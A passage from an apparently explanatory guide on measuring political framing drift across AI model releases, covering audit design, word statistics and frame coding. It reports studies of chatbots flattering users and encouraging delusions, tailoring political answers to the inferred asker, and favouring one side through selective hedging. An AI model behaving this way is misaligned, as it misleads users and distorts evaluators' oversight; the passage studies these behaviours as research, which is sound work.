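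The gap between a model's behaviour through the API and in the chat window can differ between versions, which can distort measurements of change. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in which a simulated user voiced conspiracy theories or delusions. Research assistants graded the replies for harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouragement of delusions. ChatGPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. Comparing the two versions only through the API would therefore have overstated the improvement that users saw in the chat window.

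Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with results another project obtained in August under the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. Harmful behaviours were about ten times as frequent as helpful ones in August, but by October helpful behaviours were more frequent by a similar margin. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, but such a large reversal is a strong reason to avoid undated model names.

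To collect answers from the chat window, Wang and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile for every run and a new chat for every question, switched off memory and chat history, and used accounts with the same subscription. They turned off web search where they could and sent matching questions to both routes within seconds of each other. These precautions make the answers comparable, but they also remove some features ordinary users have, such as memory.

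Collecting answers through the chat window is also slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated use. The 2024 election audit used the API because of such limits and because personalization is difficult to remove. Its researchers let models send queries to Google to approximate a chatbot with internet access.

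Researchers can reasonably put the whole question set to dated snapshots and put a small part of it to the chatbot on a regular schedule. If the chatbot's answers change while the snapshot's do not, the cause is probably the software around the model or a switch to a different model.

### Fixed questions and fresh ones

A fixed set of questions allows the most direct comparison, because every version answers the same ones. But questions can become outdated. A question about a bill in Congress means something different after the bill has passed, and a good model's answer ought to change. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data, or developers may tune a model to do well on them. Keeping the questions private helps only in part, since developers receive every prompt the evaluator sends.

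Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *GPF-LIVENEWS*, build their questions from current news to find out whether a model presents the same event differently to different people. Each round starts with recent reports from the BBC and Reuters. Every model receives the same "anchor", which is a headline with a short description.

Each prompt combines the anchor with one of 42 identities and one of seven types of question. The identities fall into six groups: race or ethnicity, religion, gender and sexuality, geography, economic position and politics. The questions ask how the news affects the user, why it matters, what it means for their community, how to interpret it in light of their values, whether it repeats stereotypes, which of its policies or actions would affect their life, and how to feel about it. Each article produces 42 × 7 = 294 prompts per model.

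Haque and colleagues do not score single answers. They put together the answers that one model gives to one type of question about one article, for all the identities in a group, and call this a bundle. The political bundle, for example, has five answers, for a conservative, a liberal, an independent, a Democrat and a socialist. The score for a bundle is the amount by which answers to different identities differ beyond ordinary random variation:

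S = max(0, D − N)

D is the average distance between answers to different identities. N, the noise floor, is the average distance between repeated answers to the same identity. The score is D minus N, or zero if N is larger than D. For example, if D is 0.050 and N is 0.014, the score is 0.036.

That last rule would be awkward for measuring drift. If identity made no difference, D would by chance be above N in some bundles and below it in others. Setting negative values of D − N to zero would leave an average above zero, so a noisier model could appear to treat people more differently. An evaluator who averages many bundles should keep the negative values.

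The main analysis calculates the "semantic" distance between two answers by comparing their words, with more weight given to rarer ones, so two answers that make the same point in different words count as far apart. Haque and colleagues repeated the analysis with a program that represents the meaning of sentences, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the original ones. A separate score measures how much the emotional tone varies.

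The pilot covered 23 models and four batches of news. Questions about policies and actions produced the most variation between identities (0.072), and questions about feelings or values the least (0.040). These figures appear to be D without the correction for noise. The average over all models was 0.050. When the researchers replaced the identities with meaningless labels such as "Group A", variation was still 0.023, nearly half as much. The system prompt probably also added to the variation, because it told each model that it was an expert in how news affects demographic groups.

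According to the protocol, its scores can support the claim that a model's answers varied more or less during the observed period, with these prompts and these news items, but not that a model is fair or biased in general, or permanently better than another. High scores are a reason for people to read the answers, because some differences are appropriate. For example, a change in pensions affects a retired person more than a student. The pilot used no human coders, so it cannot show how many of the differences were appropriate.

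GPF-LiveNews has not yet followed a model over time, but its design suggests how to do so. Its pilot gave the same articles to three generations of Anthropic's small Haiku model, so the news cannot explain the differences in their average variation, which was 0.063 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.076 for version 3.5 and 0.041 for version 4.5. Without the correction, though, the drop from 3.5 to 4.5 could mean only that the newest model repeats itself more consistently.

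If an evaluator gives each release the news of its own month, they cannot tell how much of any change in the answers comes from the news and how much from the model. New questions are therefore most useful when older releases are still available to answer them.

The best plan is to combine a fixed set of questions with a rotating set. For releases A to E, the evaluator might keep 30 questions throughout, preferably ones whose answers should not depend on events, and write 10 new ones for each round. The evaluator then puts the new questions to the latest release and to every earlier release that still runs. If answers to both sets place more emphasis on public cost in later releases, neither old questions nor one week's headlines can easily explain the change. If only the answers to the rotating set change, the developer may have tuned the model on the fixed questions, or the new questions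 may touch on matters that the fixed set leaves out.

### Who seems to be asking

Political audits usually send a question without saying who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models treat such a prompt as neutral. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree most, and checked whether each model answered more like Democrats or Republicans.

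When the prompt did not introduce the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When it began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to 14–43%. With a progressive Democrat asking instead, it was 85–93%. By Törnberg and Schimmel's preferred measure of distance, the conservative introduction moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one.

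Part of this imbalance must come from the starting point, since a model that already sides with Democrats on three questions in four has little room to move further in that direction. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the starting point is itself partly an accommodation to whoever the model assumes is asking. When asked who was probably posing the question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, often because of the multiple-choice format. They picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which one this person wanted to hear. Stating in the prompt that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI hardly changed the results.

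One objection is that "as a conservative Republican" works as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this may play some part, but they argue that it isn't the whole explanation because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. However, there are only six models, and one that starts further left has more room to move right. The models' statements about what the asker wants are better evidence, though Törnberg and Schimmel note that a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. It seems safe to conclude that a partisan introduction changes the answers a great deal, but it is less certain how much of the usual left-leaning result comes from guesses about the auditor.

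Political identities produced the least variation of the six groups in GPF-LiveNews. This doesn't necessarily contradict Törnberg and Schimmel's result, because GPF-LiveNews asked how a news story affected the user and measured the wording of the replies, while Törnberg and Schimmel asked for opinions on the most divisive questions they could find.

For the invented series, the evaluator should write most questions the way an ordinary user would and avoid the multiple-choice format. The evaluator should also ask a few of them with an introduction from a liberal user, and again with one from a conservative user. Neutral introductions seem to matter much less. On the 30 most partisan questions, a user who claimed to be a student doing homework got the same answers as one who gave no introduction, and a user who claimed to be a retiree got answers only slightly further to the right.

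### When a new version only reacts more strongly

The wording of the question can have a similar effect. In the paired questions of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, changing only the terms moved models' positions by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale. When the questions contained different assumptions, such as that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy grow, the gap was 1.14 points. Part of the 1.14-point gap may reflect models agreeing with the claim in the question rather than taking a different view of the policy. Either way, a question that mentions public services gives the model a frame before it answers, so the core questions should not contain such assumptions.

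If every version reacted to wording equally, a fixed question would still give a fair picture of change. But a new version may differ from the old one only in how strongly it reacts. These invented figures give the share of answers that put public cost first:

| Wording of the question | Release A | Release E |
|---|---|---|
| "undocumented immigrants" | 35% | 20% |
| "people without legal status" | 40% | 40% |
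| "illegal immigrants" | 45% | 60% |

An evaluator who always wrote "illegal immigrants" would report a drift towards public cost, and one who always wrote "undocumented immigrants" would report a drift away from it. Answers to the plain wording have not changed, but the gap between answers to the two loaded wordings has grown from 10 points to 40.

This is a real change that matters to users, because people who use different terms now get answers that differ more. The evaluator should report it separately from the result for the plain wording. Averaging the results for the two loaded wordings is not a reliable substitute for the plain-wording result, because their effects may not cancel out. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, questions that leaned one way moved models 0.74 points from their answers to standard survey questions, while questions that leaned the other way moved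 them only 0.23 points.

A model can evidently become more sensitive to who is asking without becoming more sensitive to the words in the question, so the evaluator has to measure the two separately. In a comparison of two Google models of the same size, answers to users described as liberal and conservative differed by 1.11 points with Gemma 2 and by 1.47 with its successor, Gemma 3. The effect of loaded terms in multiple-choice questions was almost the same in both models.

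### The language of the question

Even the direction of a change can depend on the language of the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, to three generations of OpenAI models in its official English and Spanish versions. These are the average scores on its economic scale, where lower numbers are further left:

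| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the score moved right in English and left in Spanish. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, it moved left in both languages. For GPT-3.5, switching languages changed the score by 1.05 points, which is 88% of the average gap between the three models in English.

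All the models stayed on the economic left in both languages, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not claim that a model holds different beliefs in each. The questionnaire may not be equivalent in the two languages. The scores are averages over six roles the models had to play, five of them from Argentine politics, and the study gives no margin of error for the differences between generations. It also used undated names for the OpenAI models, so someone who repeats it may get different models.

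An evaluator working in several languages should compare earlier and later releases within each language before combining results across languages. Translation is a bigger problem for a study of framing than for a questionnaire, because a term such as "undocumented" may have no equivalent with the same political associations. People who follow the debate in each country should choose the terms used for that country.

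### Saving answers before versions disappear

All of these comparisons depend on having answers from the older versions. OpenAI plans to shut down its dated snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI says a model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* likewise warns that requests to retired models will fail. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks which model the undated name gpt-5-mini will point to after its dated snapshot is shut down.

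Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research as one downside of retiring models and commits the company to preserving their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outside evaluators could question these models again only if Anthropic gave them access, but they can keep their own copies of open-weight models.

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that instead of relying on one-off audits, researchers should put the same questions to many models every day or week and keep the answers permanently. Their own project, AI Watchman, does this weekly. Their main reason is that researchers cannot go back and find out what a model would have said a year ago. A social scientist studying in 2028 whether chatbots influenced a 2026 election would need answers recorded in 2026.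 Metaxa and Engler do not expect AI companies to supply these answers, because social media platforms gave researchers only patchy access to data and AI companies have similar reasons to avoid criticism.

The main drawback is the number of answers needed. In Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work, a reliable result took 15 to 25 repetitions of the same prompt. With 40 questions, three wordings, two languages and 20 repetitions, the evaluator of the invented series would collect 4,800 answers from each release. Doing this every week for a year with a single moving alias would produce about 250,000 answers. At the pace Wang and colleagues kept to in the chat window, one round of 4,800 would take four days without a break.

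Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may threaten researchers with lawsuits, as some social media companies have done, and they ask legislators to protect audits that serve the public interest. They also call for cheaper access for researchers, public funding and shared infrastructure, so that each team does not have to pay for the same answers again.

An archive still contains only answers to questions someone thought to ask. It also cannot reproduce what a chatbot told a particular user whose history it remembered, and Metaxa and Engler expect personalization to increase. These limits matter more for choosing questions than for deciding whether to keep an archive. Broad prompts, such as a request to explain the immigration debate, are the most likely to remain useful, because later researchers can search the answers for frames nobody was looking for at the time.

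## Measuring changes in vocabulary

Vocabulary is the easiest part of framing to measure because a computer can count the words in thousands of answers and apply the same rule to every release. The evaluator can begin with a few pairs of competing terms and then search the whole vocabulary for unexpected changes. The wider search finds more changes but also produces more false alarms.

### Pairs of competing terms

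Preregistering a test means writing it down, with a date, before looking at the data. For the invented series, the evaluator could preregister comparisons of "undocumented" with "illegal immigrant" and of "path to citizenship" with "amnesty". Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the pairs for their questions by asking a language model for candidates and checking each one themselves. They point out that the two terms in a pair need not mean exactly the same thing, because a label can imply a claim. For instance, "amnesty" implies that an offence is being forgiven, while "path to citizenship" leaves open whether there was an offence.

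The simplest measure is how often a model uses one term as a share of its uses of two competing terms. Suppose release A uses "undocumented" 120 times and "illegal immigrant" 40 times, while release E uses each term 80 times. The share of "undocumented" has fallen from 75% to 50%. Longer answers or more frequent mentions of immigrants would not change this figure by themselves. But the share can miss a shift to a third term. If release E had mostly switched to "people without legal status", the original pair would make up only a small part of its references to this group, so the evaluator should count neutral terms too.

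The counting rules also need to be written down. "Illegal" alone is a poor search term, since an answer may say that it is illegal to hire someone without papers. An answer that explains why some people object to the phrase "illegal immigrant" mentions the phrase without adopting it. When the question contains one of the terms, the model may just be repeating it, so the main count should use only the questions with plain wording.

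### Searching the whole vocabulary

A list of pairs can't reveal a change that its author didn't think of. For an open search, the evaluator ranks every word by how much its use differs between release A's answers and release E's. The ranking depends heavily on the formula, as *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed with speeches on abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000.

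Subtracting one party's rate of using each word from the other's put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one. The rates for very common words can differ by a large amount through chance alone. Ratios have the opposite fault of favouring rare words. The odds of a Republican using "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense, but the figure for "April" was 7.4. Some researchers delete common words first. Monroe and colleagues advise against it because this would remove "her", which has political content in a debate on abortion.

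Their own measure combines a ratio with an estimate of how uncertain that ratio is. For one word, the difference between the two releases is:

δ = ln[(a + k) / (T_A + K − a − k)] − ln[(e + k) / (T_E + K − e − k)]

Here a and e are the numbers of times the word occurs in the answers from releases A and E, T_A and T_E are the total numbers of words in those answers, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each bracket gives the word's odds, which are its count divided by the count of all other words. The difference between the two logarithms is called a log-odds ratio.

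The prior counts, k and K, work as if the evaluator had already read K words of typical text and found the word k times. Statisticians call this an informative Dirichlet prior. "Informative" means that k reflects how often the word occurs in a larger body of text. Monroe and colleagues took these word frequencies from Senate speeches on all topics. The prior pulls each estimate towards "no difference", most strongly where there is little data.

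Dividing δ by its approximate standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, gives a z-score:

z = δ / √(1/(a + k) + 1/(e + k))

If nothing had changed and every word were an independent draw, z would lie beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

In the invented series, "undocumented" occurs 120 times in 50,000 words of release A and 80 times in 50,000 words of release E. Together that is 0.2% of the text, so for a prior of 5,000 words the evaluator sets k at 10. Then δ = ln(130/54,870) − ln(90/54,910), or about 0.37, which means that the odds of the word are about 45% higher in release A. The standard error is √(1/130 + 1/90), or about 0.137, and z is about 2.7. Two other invented words, with priors set in the same way, show what the formula does:

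| Word | Release A | Release E | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3,000 | 2,900 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| undocumented | 120 | 80 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| sanctuary | 3 | 0 | 3.04 | 1.2 |

"Undocumented" has the highest z-score, although "the" has the largest difference in counts and "sanctuary" has the largest ratio. On the Senate speeches, the method picked out words that a reader would recognize as each side's frame. Republicans spoke of the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats spoke of the woman and her right to choose. Adding the informative prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" on the Republican list with words such as "alive", "infant" and "brutal".

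### Why the z-scores look too certain

A z-score of 2.7 means that chance would produce so large a gap less than once in a hundred comparisons if each word were a separate draw. But an answer that uses "undocumented" once will probably use it again, so chance produces gaps this large more often than that.

Suppose that each release gave 250 answers of 200 words, and that every answer containing the word used it four times. The 120 occurrences in release A then come from only 30 answers, and the 80 in release E from 20. Comparing 30 with 20 answers out of 250 gives a z-score of about 1.5, which is weak evidence of a difference between the releases. Repeated answers to the same question also resemble one another, which weakens the evidence further. An easy first precaution is to count the answers that contain a word instead of its occurrences.

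An open search also produces false positives. If the evaluator tests 5,000 words at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about 250 will still appear significant. Some will look political, and the evaluator could easily invent an explanation for them. The number will vary because the prior makes rare words less likely to pass the test, while clustering makes others more likely to pass.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 5,000 gives a cut-off at a z-score of about 4.4, and "undocumented" would fall below it even before any correction for clustering. Another is to search for words in the answers to half of the questions and test the best candidates on the other half. Two or three preregistered pairs need much less correction, so the evaluator should report them separately from the search results.

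### One number for the whole vocabulary

An evaluator may also want a single figure for how far two releases differ. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For each word, p is its share of release A's text, q is its share of release E's, and m is the average of the two. Σ means the sum over all words. The result is 0 if both releases use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. It also measures how much information, in bits, one randomly chosen word gives about which release it came from. For the pair of terms above, with shares of 75% and 25% in release A and 50% each in release E, the divergence is about 0.05. The divergence does not show whether usage moved towards "illegal immigrant" or away from it.

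The measured divergence is also biased upward. Two samples from the same release never match exactly, and since the divergence can't be negative, the chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. By a standard approximation, two sets of 50,000 words with a vocabulary of 5,000 would have a divergence of roughly 0.036 even if both releases used words at the same rates. With 25,000 words each, it would be about twice that. A release would therefore seem to have drifted further if the evaluator collected less text from it.

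This bias can reverse a historical conclusion. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016, which contained 508,352 different two-word phrases. They measured how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. With so many phrases, a large number occur only a few times, and often only one party happens to use them. The naive estimate treats each of these as a sign of party, and it implied that the parties' language was no further apart in recent years than in the past.

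To show the problem, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned speakers to parties at random and recalculated the measure. With random labels, the observer should have done no better than chance. The naive measure still showed large differences between the parties, and these rose and fell over the decades much as they had with the real labels. Removing rare phrases did not fix this, even when the researchers removed 99% of the vocabulary.

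Their simplest correction is a leave-out estimate. It scores each of a speaker's phrases by how partisan the phrase is in everyone else's speeches, so the speaker's own chance choices can't count as evidence about that speaker. The main results come from a more elaborate method that shrinks small differences to zero. The chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from one minute of speech was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. The rise came mostly from the words the parties used on a given topic, rather than the topics they chose.

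The random-label check is easy to reproduce. The evaluator shuffles the labels "A" and "E" among whole answers to the same question, recalculates the divergence, and repeats this a thousand times. The real divergence matters only if it is clearly larger than the shuffled ones. Shuffling whole answers keeps words repeated within an answer together, so the check also accounts for that clustering. Comparing equal amounts of text from every release also helps.

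### Partisan word lists

Divergences and z-scores do not show whether a change has a political direction. An evaluator can check this by comparing the model's words with those of politicians. Rozado (2025) did this for 20 conversational models in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank.

Rozado took remarks in Congress from 2010 to 2022 and picked the 1,000 two-word terms that most distinguished each party, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases" for Republicans. To remove congressional jargon, he kept only terms that also occurred fairly often in the New York Times. He then had the models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures. For each model, he calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its use of the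 terms and the Democrats' use, then subtracted the same measure for the Republicans. Taking the difference probably removes much of the small-sample bias, since both divergences are calculated from the same model text.

All 20 models were closer to the Democrats. Six base models, which had not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot, leaned the same way but much less. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results had a correlation of 0.80 with the outlets' political ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies media bias.

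That is good evidence that the method can rank newspapers, but it doesn't show that the zero point is neutral. Rozado also tested a model he calls RightwingGPT, which had extra training on right-leaning text, and it used only slightly more Republican terms than Democratic ones. He suggests that Democratic terms such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday language than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". If so, any model that writes like an ordinary person will look somewhat Democratic.

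A fixed error of this kind matters less when measuring drift, because it affects releases A and E equally and cancels out in the comparison. It no longer cancels out if the model's general style changes. A release that used more everyday English would move towards the Democratic list without any political change.

Many of the terms also indicate the subject more than how it is framed. An answer about immigration, for example, almost has to mention the southern border. Gentzkow and colleagues found that most of the partisan difference lies within topics, which suggests building the list from speeches on immigration alone. The list would then reflect how politicians talk about the issue, not how often they do.

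The party associated with a term can also change. In Congress, "tax relief" and "minimum wage" each moved between the parties before becoming associated with one. Monroe and colleagues found that "Iraq" in defence speeches was neutral before September 11, 2001, became Republican afterwards, and then shifted towards the Democrats as the cost of the war rose. An evaluator who updated the word list with each new model release could mistake a change in politicians' language for a change in the model. It is safer to score every release with the same list and, when a newer list becomes available, to rescore them all with that one too.

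Someone should also read the list before using it. Monroe and colleagues note that earlier studies had identified "meth" as the most Republican word and "motorway" as a British Labour Party word.

### Hedges, verbs and named actors

Two releases of a model can use the same nouns and still treat the two sides of an issue differently. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) studied edits that Wikipedia's editors made to remove bias from articles, and found two kinds of bias. Framing bias comes from words that praise or that belong to one side's perspective. Epistemological bias is less obvious, and comes from wording that presents a claim as true or doubtful. For example, "economists point out that immigrants raise wages" presents the claim as true, and changing "point out" to "claim" casts doubt on it. Hedges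 such as "may" and "some argue" also weaken a claim.

A total count of hedges is a poor measure of fairness because it leaves out which claims are hedged. Suppose release A hedges 20% of its sentences about families and 20% of those about cost, while release E hedges 30% and 10%. If each release has as many sentences about families as about cost, the overall rate is 20% for both, but release E presents the harm to families as less certain than release A did and the cost as more certain. To measure this shift, a coder or a judge model (a language model that labels the answers) first has to identify which consideration each sentence supports.

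*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques by which a model can favour one side while appearing neutral, including selective hedging, the passive voice and the assignment of causes. The paper points out that each is defensible on its own, so the bias shows only across many answers. It also gives an example that a word count could not detect, in which a sentence that first grants that a speech went well and then mentions its controversial claims leaves a worse impression than one that uses the same words but makes these points in the opposite order.

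The passive voice is easier to count. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026), a study of how companies talk to investors, divides the number of passive sentences by the total number of sentences. It distinguishes passives that name the actor ("The forecast was revised by the analysts") from those that don't ("The forecast was revised"). The equivalent for immigration is the difference between "the parents were deported by officers" and "the parents were deported". An evaluator should count the two kinds separately, because only the second leaves out who acted.

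Even so, a count of passives would find none in the two sample answers from releases A and E. A close reader might notice that both put an act in place of a person by turning a verb such as "deport" into a noun, which linguists call nominalization. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), an analysis of research on generative AI in universities, found 800 passives, of which 780 named no actor, and 1,152 nominalizations related to responsibility, as in "governance is needed". It judged the nominalizations more significant, though its counts are imprecise because they come from rough rules.

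A more direct approach is to list the possible actors and record how each one appears. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) did this for 444 texts in which four models reasoned about forecasting questions on the war in Ukraine. Russia was the first actor mentioned in 76–86% of the texts, and it was the grammatical subject 1.4 to 2 times as often as Ukraine. "Capture" appeared near Russia 143 times and near Ukraine 16 times. The study treats these differences as a bias towards the attacker, but an army on the offensive does capture more territory, and a question about whether Russia will take a town is likely to be answered in sentences with Russia as the subject. The counts also depend on how close words are to each other, which is only a rough guide to who did what.

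Comparing releases that answer the same questions removes part of this difficulty, because both releases respond to the same facts and wording. For the invented series, the actors would include the government, border officers, migrants, employers and taxpayers. The evaluator would record which actors each answer names, which comes first, and which are the subjects of verbs such as "break", "separate", "hire" and "pay". If migrants were the subject of "break" in both releases but "separate" no longer had a human subject in release E, release E would name fewer people as responsible for dividing families.

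None of these markers is a recognized test of bias. In *Politifact Language Audit*, Card, Lin and Smith (2018) searched the language of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, for signs that it treated the political parties differently. They began by warning that there was no established method for finding such signs. Reporting several markers side by side is better than merging them into one score.

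### Changes in general style

The words that models favour also change for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from four companies rewrite the summaries of 2,000 research papers from 2022. Newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate", which were once seen as typical of ChatGPT. Most of the models overused "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano did not. In real papers, the use of "together" fell and then rose sharply, probably because older and newer models differ in how often they use it.

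Punctuation changes too. For *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Freeburg had twelve models write essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, while two Llama models from Meta used none. Freeburg also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly acknowledged that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes in response to users' preferences. When Freeburg told the models to write plain prose, headings and bullet points almost disappeared, but several models kept using em dashes. An evaluator could use such an instruction to make the layout of answers more alike, but it would not remove every other habit.

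OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a lasting drift in vocabulary that had no political meaning. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it was still climbing several releases later. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". An evaluator who looked only at political questions could have found the word in the answers and tried to explain it politically.

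Training in which people choose the answers they prefer is probably part of the cause. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that a Llama model used more after such training than before it, and found that people preferred texts containing many of them. If each release goes through a new round of this training, the words it overuses can change too.

Answer length can even reverse a result. In the worked example, "undocumented" fell from 2.4 to 1.6 occurrences per 1,000 words. If release E's answers were 400 words long instead of 200, so that its 50,000 words came from 125 answers rather than 250, the word would rise from 0.48 to 0.64 occurrences per answer. The evaluator should give both figures, because the rate per 1,000 words describes how the model writes, while the rate per answer describes how often a reader meets the word.

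For markers that can occur in any text, such as hedges or words about money, the best safeguard is a set of control topics without political content. These should use the same tasks as the political questions. The evaluator could ask each release to explain why cooks disagree about rinsing rice, or to compare the cases for and against stretching before a run. The change on the control topics shows how much the model's style has changed in general. These are invented rates per 1,000 words:

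| Marker | Immigration, A | Immigration, E | Control, A | Control, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 12 | 18 | 10 | 15 |
| Words about cost | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 |

Hedges rose by half on both kinds of topic, so this is a change in general style. Words about cost doubled in the answers on immigration but rose by only a quarter in the control answers. Dividing 2 by 1.25 gives 1.6, a rise of 60% that general style does not explain.

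The earlier question about building a bypass is disputed but not partisan. If hedges increased on immigration and the bypass but not on rice, the company probably changed how its model handles disagreements of any kind.

Control topics can also test the search method. Monroe and colleagues ran one version of their analysis on senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no difference between the parties. They found only a handful of words with a very slight lean, such as "football" for Republicans. An evaluator who runs the open search on the answers about rice should expect some words to differ between releases, because style changes. If words such as "burden" and "taxpayer" also differ in the rice answers, they are poor evidence of drift in the answers about immigration.

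## Measuring changes in frames and emphasis

Word counts miss a frame when an answer expresses it in unexpected vocabulary. Finding such frames requires reading each answer and applying the codebook. A study can involve thousands of answers, so evaluators often have a judge model label them. The evaluators then have to convert the labels into numbers they can compare across releases. They also have to keep the labelling consistent, or a change in the judge will look like a change in the model.

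### From codes to numbers

The simplest measure is the share of answers that contain a frame. It would not separate the two invented answers from releases A and E, because both mention public cost and both mention separated families. Measures of emphasis do separate them:

| Measure | Cost, A | Cost, E | Families, A | Families, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the words | 15% | 33% | 60% | 18% |
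| Share of the answer before the first mention | 67% | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| Opens the answer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closes the answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The figures for families combine the codebook's frames on separation and on living in fear. The last two rows exclude the remarks that people disagree and that the choice depends on values, because neither remark contains a frame.

These measures can also change one at a time across a full set of answers. Suppose release B adds a sentence about cost to answers that used to omit it, so more answers contain the frame. If release C expands that sentence into a paragraph, the frame takes up more of the text. If release D moves the paragraph to the top, only the frame's position changes. The model could remain neutral on legalization throughout. In the letter-writing task, where the evaluator sets the stance, release A's letters in favour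 might argue from family unity and release E's from tax revenue.

Coding sentence by sentence is easiest. Coders of newspaper articles agreed poorly on where a framed passage begins and ends, and with fixed units they don't have to decide. If a sentence contains two frames, the evaluator can divide its words equally between them. Measuring emphasis as a share of the text also prevents longer answers from seeming to stress everything more, although they still have more room to mention a frame at least once.

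The average position of a frame's first mention can mislead, because it is calculated only from answers that mention the frame. Suppose that 40 of release A's 100 answers mention cost, on average a fifth of the way through. Release E's answers show the same pattern, except that 20 more of them mention cost, four-fifths of the way through. The average first mention moves from 20% to 40% of the way through, which suggests that cost has been moved later, even though the only change is that more answers mention it. Counting the answers that mention cost in their first third avoids this problem, since an answer that never mentions cost counts as a no.

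When every release summarizes the same article, the article's own frames serve as the baseline. Coders label those frames once, and the evaluator records which ones each release keeps. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues used a cruder measure that needs no codebook. They divided product reviews and news interviews into thirds and had a program estimate how closely a model's summary resembled each third. Between 4% and 8% of the summaries by four small models were clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle.

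The same study compared the tone of each summary with that of its source. Depending on the model and the kind of text, 14% to 35% of the summaries had a different tone, mostly because a positive or negative text became neutral or a neutral one became negative. Neither measure identifies a frame. A summary may also follow the beginning of a news report because reporters usually put the main facts there. But that is equally true for every release that summarizes the same report, so it would not explain a change between releases.

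### Studies of framing in model text

In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to separate framing from stance in model text. They had eleven open models, all now several generations old, write 1,000 headlines on each of 14 topics. To find a model's stance, they had it write further headlines for and against a proposal, then checked which group its ordinary headlines resembled more. They divided framing into content and style. For content, they recorded which of the 15 generic dimensions from the Policy Frames Codebook appeared and which people, countries and institutions the headlines named. For style, they recorded whether the headlines were positive or negative about them.

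Models on the same side of an issue often stressed different things. Two sizes of Llama 2 both supported same-sex marriage, but the larger one referred to its legalization in 32% of the relevant headlines and the smaller one in 15%. The smaller one named the Supreme Court almost twice as often as the average model. The four models that Bang and colleagues compared looked much alike on the generic dimensions, with the most variation in fairness and equality. Names were the more sensitive measure here, probably because the generic dimensions are broad enough to fit any issue.

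The stance measure would need a change to track a model over time. Each model's own headlines define the two ends of its scale, so if release E wrote more extreme headlines against legalization than release A, their stance scores could differ even if their ordinary headlines were the same. Using the same reference headlines for every release would prevent this.

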